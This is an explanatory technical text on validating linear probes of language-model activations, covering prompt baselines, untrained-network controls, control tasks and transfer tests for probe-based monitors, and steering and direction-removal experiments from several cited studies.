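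The contrast between the refusal and correctness labels is less certain than it looks in the table, because Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers. When Kazei replaced its grades with those of a Gemini model that could search the web, the refusal probe's margin over the word-based baseline fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points, while the correctness probe's rose from 6.0 to 9.8. The word-based baseline isn't the strongest one for correctness, so 9.8 overstates that probe's advantage. Still, changing the grader reversed which label gained more from the activations.

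A margin of this kind can't show that the information is missing from the prompt. Kazei has the models always choose the most probable next token, so the prompt determines the answer and therefore whether it is a refusal. The activations are also computed from the prompt, so by the data processing inequality they can't contain more information about the label than the prompt does. A margin shows only that the label is easier to read from the activations than from the features the researcher thought to include.

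Kazei calls his baselines a likely lower bound on what a text classifier could achieve. Belinkov describes a stronger comparison, training a model to predict the label directly from the raw input. If a fine-tuned language model could predict Qwen's refusals from the questions as well as the probe does, the probe's 7.4-point lead would mostly reflect the weakness of word counts as a baseline.

A small margin over a prompt baseline can also mislead, because simple features of the questions in a dataset may already predict the label. On Kazei's own questions, the correctness probe for Llama 3.2 3B was 24.9 points above the majority-class rate but only 2.4 above the strongest prompt baseline. Llama answered almost no questions about later events correctly, so the year in the question was a very good predictor of correctness. On balanced samples from PopQA and TriviaQA, two public collections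 of factual questions, the probe beat the strongest prompt baseline by 24.9 and 21.3 points. Llama's activations do contain more information about correctness than those simple features, but this was hard to see on Kazei's own questions.

In the running example, the researcher would fit the text classifier on the same five folds, choose its penalty on the same inner folds, and bootstrap the difference in AUROC. This difference is harder to measure than a difference between two layers, since a probe and a word-based classifier make less similar mistakes than two probes do. If each AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.04 and the two have a correlation of 0.5, the difference also has a standard deviation of 0.04. Detecting a difference with 80% power requires a true gap of about 0.11, so 60 positives may not be enough to tell a probe at 0.82 from a text classifier at 0.75.

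### Another model's activations

Hand-made features miss properties of the prompt such as ambiguity, which language models represent by default. A second language model's activations can therefore capture more of the prompt. If they predict the first model's behaviour as well as that model's own activations do, the signal probably comes from the prompt.

One control of this kind is Jalal-Kamali's use of Llama-3.2-1B to predict when Llama-3.3-70B would ask a clarifying question. The large model peaks at about 37 points of balanced accuracy above chance, and the small model's 0.72 accounts for 22 of those points. Jalal-Kamali gives the remaining gap as 14 points, but it is 11 or 15 when measured from the two ends of the large model's plateau.

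The gap between the two models' scores is uncertain because there are only 100 prompts. If the scores were independent, the gap's standard error would be about 6 points, and its 95% interval would run from roughly 3 to 25 points. Using the same prompts for both models should narrow that interval, but choosing the large model's best layer makes the gap look slightly too big.

The difference in size, which may let the larger model represent ambiguity in more detail, is harder to deal with. A fairer control would use two models of similar ability and predict each one's behaviour from both sets of activations. These AUROCs are invented:

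| | Faults of model A | Faults of model B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of model A | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Activations of model B | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Each model's activations do best on its own faults, by an average of 0.08, and neither of two other explanations accounts for this. If model A only represented prompts in more detail, its activations would do better in both columns. If A's faults were only easier to predict, both rows would be higher in the column for A's faults.

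### Networks that never learned anything

A signal that comes from training should be weaker in an untrained network. To test this, the researcher keeps the architecture but replaces the trained weights with random ones, then repeats the sweep on the same prompts. Each prompt keeps its label, so every cue in the text remains available. The p-value is computed as before, with random networks in place of shuffles.

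*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to BERT with 100 random reinitialisations. In the first experiment, linear probes predict whether a film review is positive from activations averaged over each of 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT do much better than guessing, but none is statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks.

Random layers can produce this result because they still pass on which words a sentence contains, and a linear probe can learn that the vector for "awful" goes with negative reviews. The trained network's advantage over the random networks grows in the later layers, so the test may have missed a real difference there.

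The second experiment uses 500 sentences and predicts each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. The trained network's scores are again well above the majority-class rate, but only the middle layers remain significantly above the random networks, and by much less. The tests also treat each layer separately. A Bonferroni correction over BERT's 12 layers would need at least 239 random networks instead of 100. The existing 100 would be enough to set a maximum-over-layers threshold, using the score from each random network's best layer.

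The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already linearly readable from the word vectors, and it survives the random layers. The comparison measures how much the trained network adds. So although a probe can read the sentiment label, the scores are no evidence that BERT's training made it more readable.

Randomising every weight also removes whatever the model learned about individual words, so the test does not separate the contribution of the word vectors from that of the layers above them. A third experiment does this by keeping the trained embeddings of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and randomising only the layers, again 100 times. Linear probes then predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. At the embedding, the probe explains about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers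 reduce this to about 38% by the end of the network.

The trained layers do slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference is about 25 times the standard deviation among random networks. That ratio measures how certain the difference is, and it can be high even for a small improvement because random networks of the same design score nearly alike. The experiment supports the claim that training the layers made location easier to read, but most of what a probe finds is already present before the first layer.

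To test a claim about what the layers computed, the better control keeps the embeddings and randomizes only the layers. In the running example, random layers would still mix earlier tokens into the last one, so a probe there might detect the date. If the trained model's curve were no higher than the control's, its rise from the embedding would come from mixing tokens. If it were higher, training would have made the label more readable, but possibly by improving the representation of dates or topics rather than by creating a signal about upcoming errors.

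### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examines what the probe itself might be learning. When labels belong to words, as parts of speech do, the same words appear in the training and test sentences. A probe could memorize that "table" is a noun and "eat" is a verb, and score well without using any information about grammar that the model encodes.

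In a control task, each distinct word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so a probe can do well on new sentences only by memorizing each word's label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe with 0.95 accuracy on parts of speech and 0.70 on the control has a selectivity of 0.25. Belinkov reports that Hewitt and Liang found high selectivity for linear probes and low selectivity for nonlinear ones, even where the nonlinear probes were very accurate.

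In a control task, each word keeps the same label in every sentence, so a probe can score well on held-out sentences by memorizing a list of words and their labels. When labels are shuffled across examples instead, "table" may be a noun in one sentence and a verb in the next, so the list does not help and the score stays near chance. The null band therefore shows only how high a probe can score by luck, and a control task is a way to measure how high it can score by memorization.

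Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to extend the idea to labels of whole sentences. The prompts in the running example are all different, so the probe has no repeated item to memorise. But if the prompts come from a few dozen templates, the researcher can give each template a random label and include every template in both the training and test folds. The score then measures how much a probe gains by recognising the template.

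High selectivity does not show that the model computed the label. If the word vectors already separate nouns from verbs, a probe at the embedding can be highly selective before any layer has run.

### The objection from monitoring

A probe that predicts faulty tool calls is useful to a company that wants an alarm for them, whether it detects dates, a topic or some early sign of the error. For this purpose, the company doesn't need to claim anything about what the model computed or uses, so it can leave out the random networks and control tasks.

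A monitor has to work on prompts that were unavailable when the probe was fitted. Suppose a software update fixes the date problem in the running example and the remaining faults are unrelated to dates. The AUROC of a probe that had learned the date rule would drop from 0.83 to 0.5. Cross-validation could not have revealed this, because dates and faults occurred together in all five folds.

The relevant test is transfer, in which the researcher fits the probe on one dataset and scores it on another without changing the weights, means, standard deviations or principal components. Kazei does this for correctness probes on three datasets (his own questions, PopQA and TriviaQA), which gives six source-target pairs per model. He measures each margin over the majority-class rate of the target dataset.

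| Model | Average margin within a dataset | Average margin after transfer | Transfers above the majority-class rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.9 points | 15.2 points | 5 of 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.1 | −7.0 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.7 | −1.2 | 3 of 6 |

A probe's accuracy within one dataset does not show whether it will transfer to another. Llama's probe keeps about four fifths of its margin when tested on a different dataset. When trained on either public collection, it was about 94% accurate on Kazei's questions, slightly better than a probe trained on those questions. Gemma's probe scored well within each dataset, but the version trained on Kazei's questions was only 38.3% accurate on PopQA, where always predicting "wrong" would have scored 80.2%. These figures imply that it labelled more than half of Gemma's wrong answers as correct.

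Accuracy can collapse even when the signal is still there. If PopQA questions shift all the activations in one direction, every score s moves by the same amount and the old threshold is in the wrong place, even if the probe still ranks the answers well. AUROC on the new data would show whether the ranking has survived. If it has, the threshold is easy to correct with some labelled examples from the new source. Otherwise, the probe has to be retrained.

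Successful transfer does not rule out prompt cues either, because a cue such as an obscure name can work in several datasets. Llama's case is stronger because its probes also beat the prompt baselines on PopQA and TriviaQA. Someone building a monitor should run both comparisons and check whether a simpler method gives the same answer. In a sample of 60 questions that Kazei used for another purpose, all 30 of Qwen's refusals began with typical refusal wording, but only 3 of 30 wrong answers did. Checking the first generated token would have given a balanced accuracy of 0.95 on that sample, compared with 0.874 for the probe on the full set.

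### From readable to used

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on data where a linguistic property was the same in every example, so it could not help with the task. As Belinkov recounts, probes could still learn to predict the property from those models' activations. Showing that a model uses a property therefore requires changing its activations and measuring the effect on its output.

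Jalal-Kamali computed the difference of class means at layer 40 from half of the prompts, then added multiples of it to the model's activations while the model answered the other half. With nothing added, the model asked a clarifying question for 40% of the prompts. The largest multiples reduced this to 0% in one direction and raised it to 86% in the other. At those multiples, the added vector was about as large as a typical activation at that layer.

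A good probe does not guarantee that pushing activations along its direction will control the property it predicts. When Kazei pushed Qwen's activations along the refusal probe's direction, all 30 of the wrong answers he tested began with refusal wording at the strongest setting, though only 9 became full refusals. At moderate strengths, neither random directions nor the direction of a probe fitted to shuffled labels had this effect. Pushing along the correctness direction changed a few borderline answers, about equally whichever way he pushed. Correctness can be read from Qwen's activations, but Kazei found no way to control it through the probe's direction.

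Pushing activations along a direction shows that the direction can change the behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on it. The usual next step is to remove the direction by subtracting each activation's component along it. When Jalal-Kamali did this at all 80 layers, clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 on one half of the prompts and from 23 to 5 on the other. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23 questions, respectively.

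Jiang argues that removing one direction does not test whether the model needs the information. Suppose an activation stores a label y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the label perfectly from the second. If the model uses the first copy, its performance collapses even though the activation still contains the label. If it uses the second, its performance does not change even though it depends on the label completely.

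Real networks behave like this example. In a small model trained to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, a probe reached an accuracy of 0.987. Jiang then removed the probe's direction, and a refitted probe reached 0.988. Jalal-Kamali's result therefore shows that the behaviour depends heavily on one direction. It does not show that removing that direction erased the model's information about whether to ask.

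A better test is to remove the probe's direction, refit the probe, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance. The researcher then deletes all of these directions while the model runs and compares the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models fine-tuned on the odd-or-even task, deleting the probe directions removed 71% and 89% of the accuracy above chance, while deleting random ones removed less than 3%. Removing single directions had suggested that these representations hardly mattered.

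Even this test covers only what a linear probe can detect. In one of Jiang's small models, deleting 23 directions brought a refitted probe down to 0.514, with chance at 0.5, but the model still solved the task. The deletion was at the last of four layers, and everything the output depends on has to pass through that point, so the information must have survived in a nonlinear form. In most runs on the pretrained models, the probe was still above chance after the maximum of 256 directions had been deleted.

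Jiang also compared layers in two pretrained models that had learned to track how deeply brackets were nested. In Pythia-160M, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but removing its direction reduced accuracy most at layer 7, by 30 points. In Mamba-130M, which is not a transformer, the probe was most accurate at layer 23, where removal reduced accuracy by less than one point, compared with 46 points at layer 19. Removing one direction measures only how sensitive a layer is to that change, and the results varied widely between training runs. Still, a researcher who used the peak of the probe curve to choose where to intervene would have picked the wrong layer in both models.
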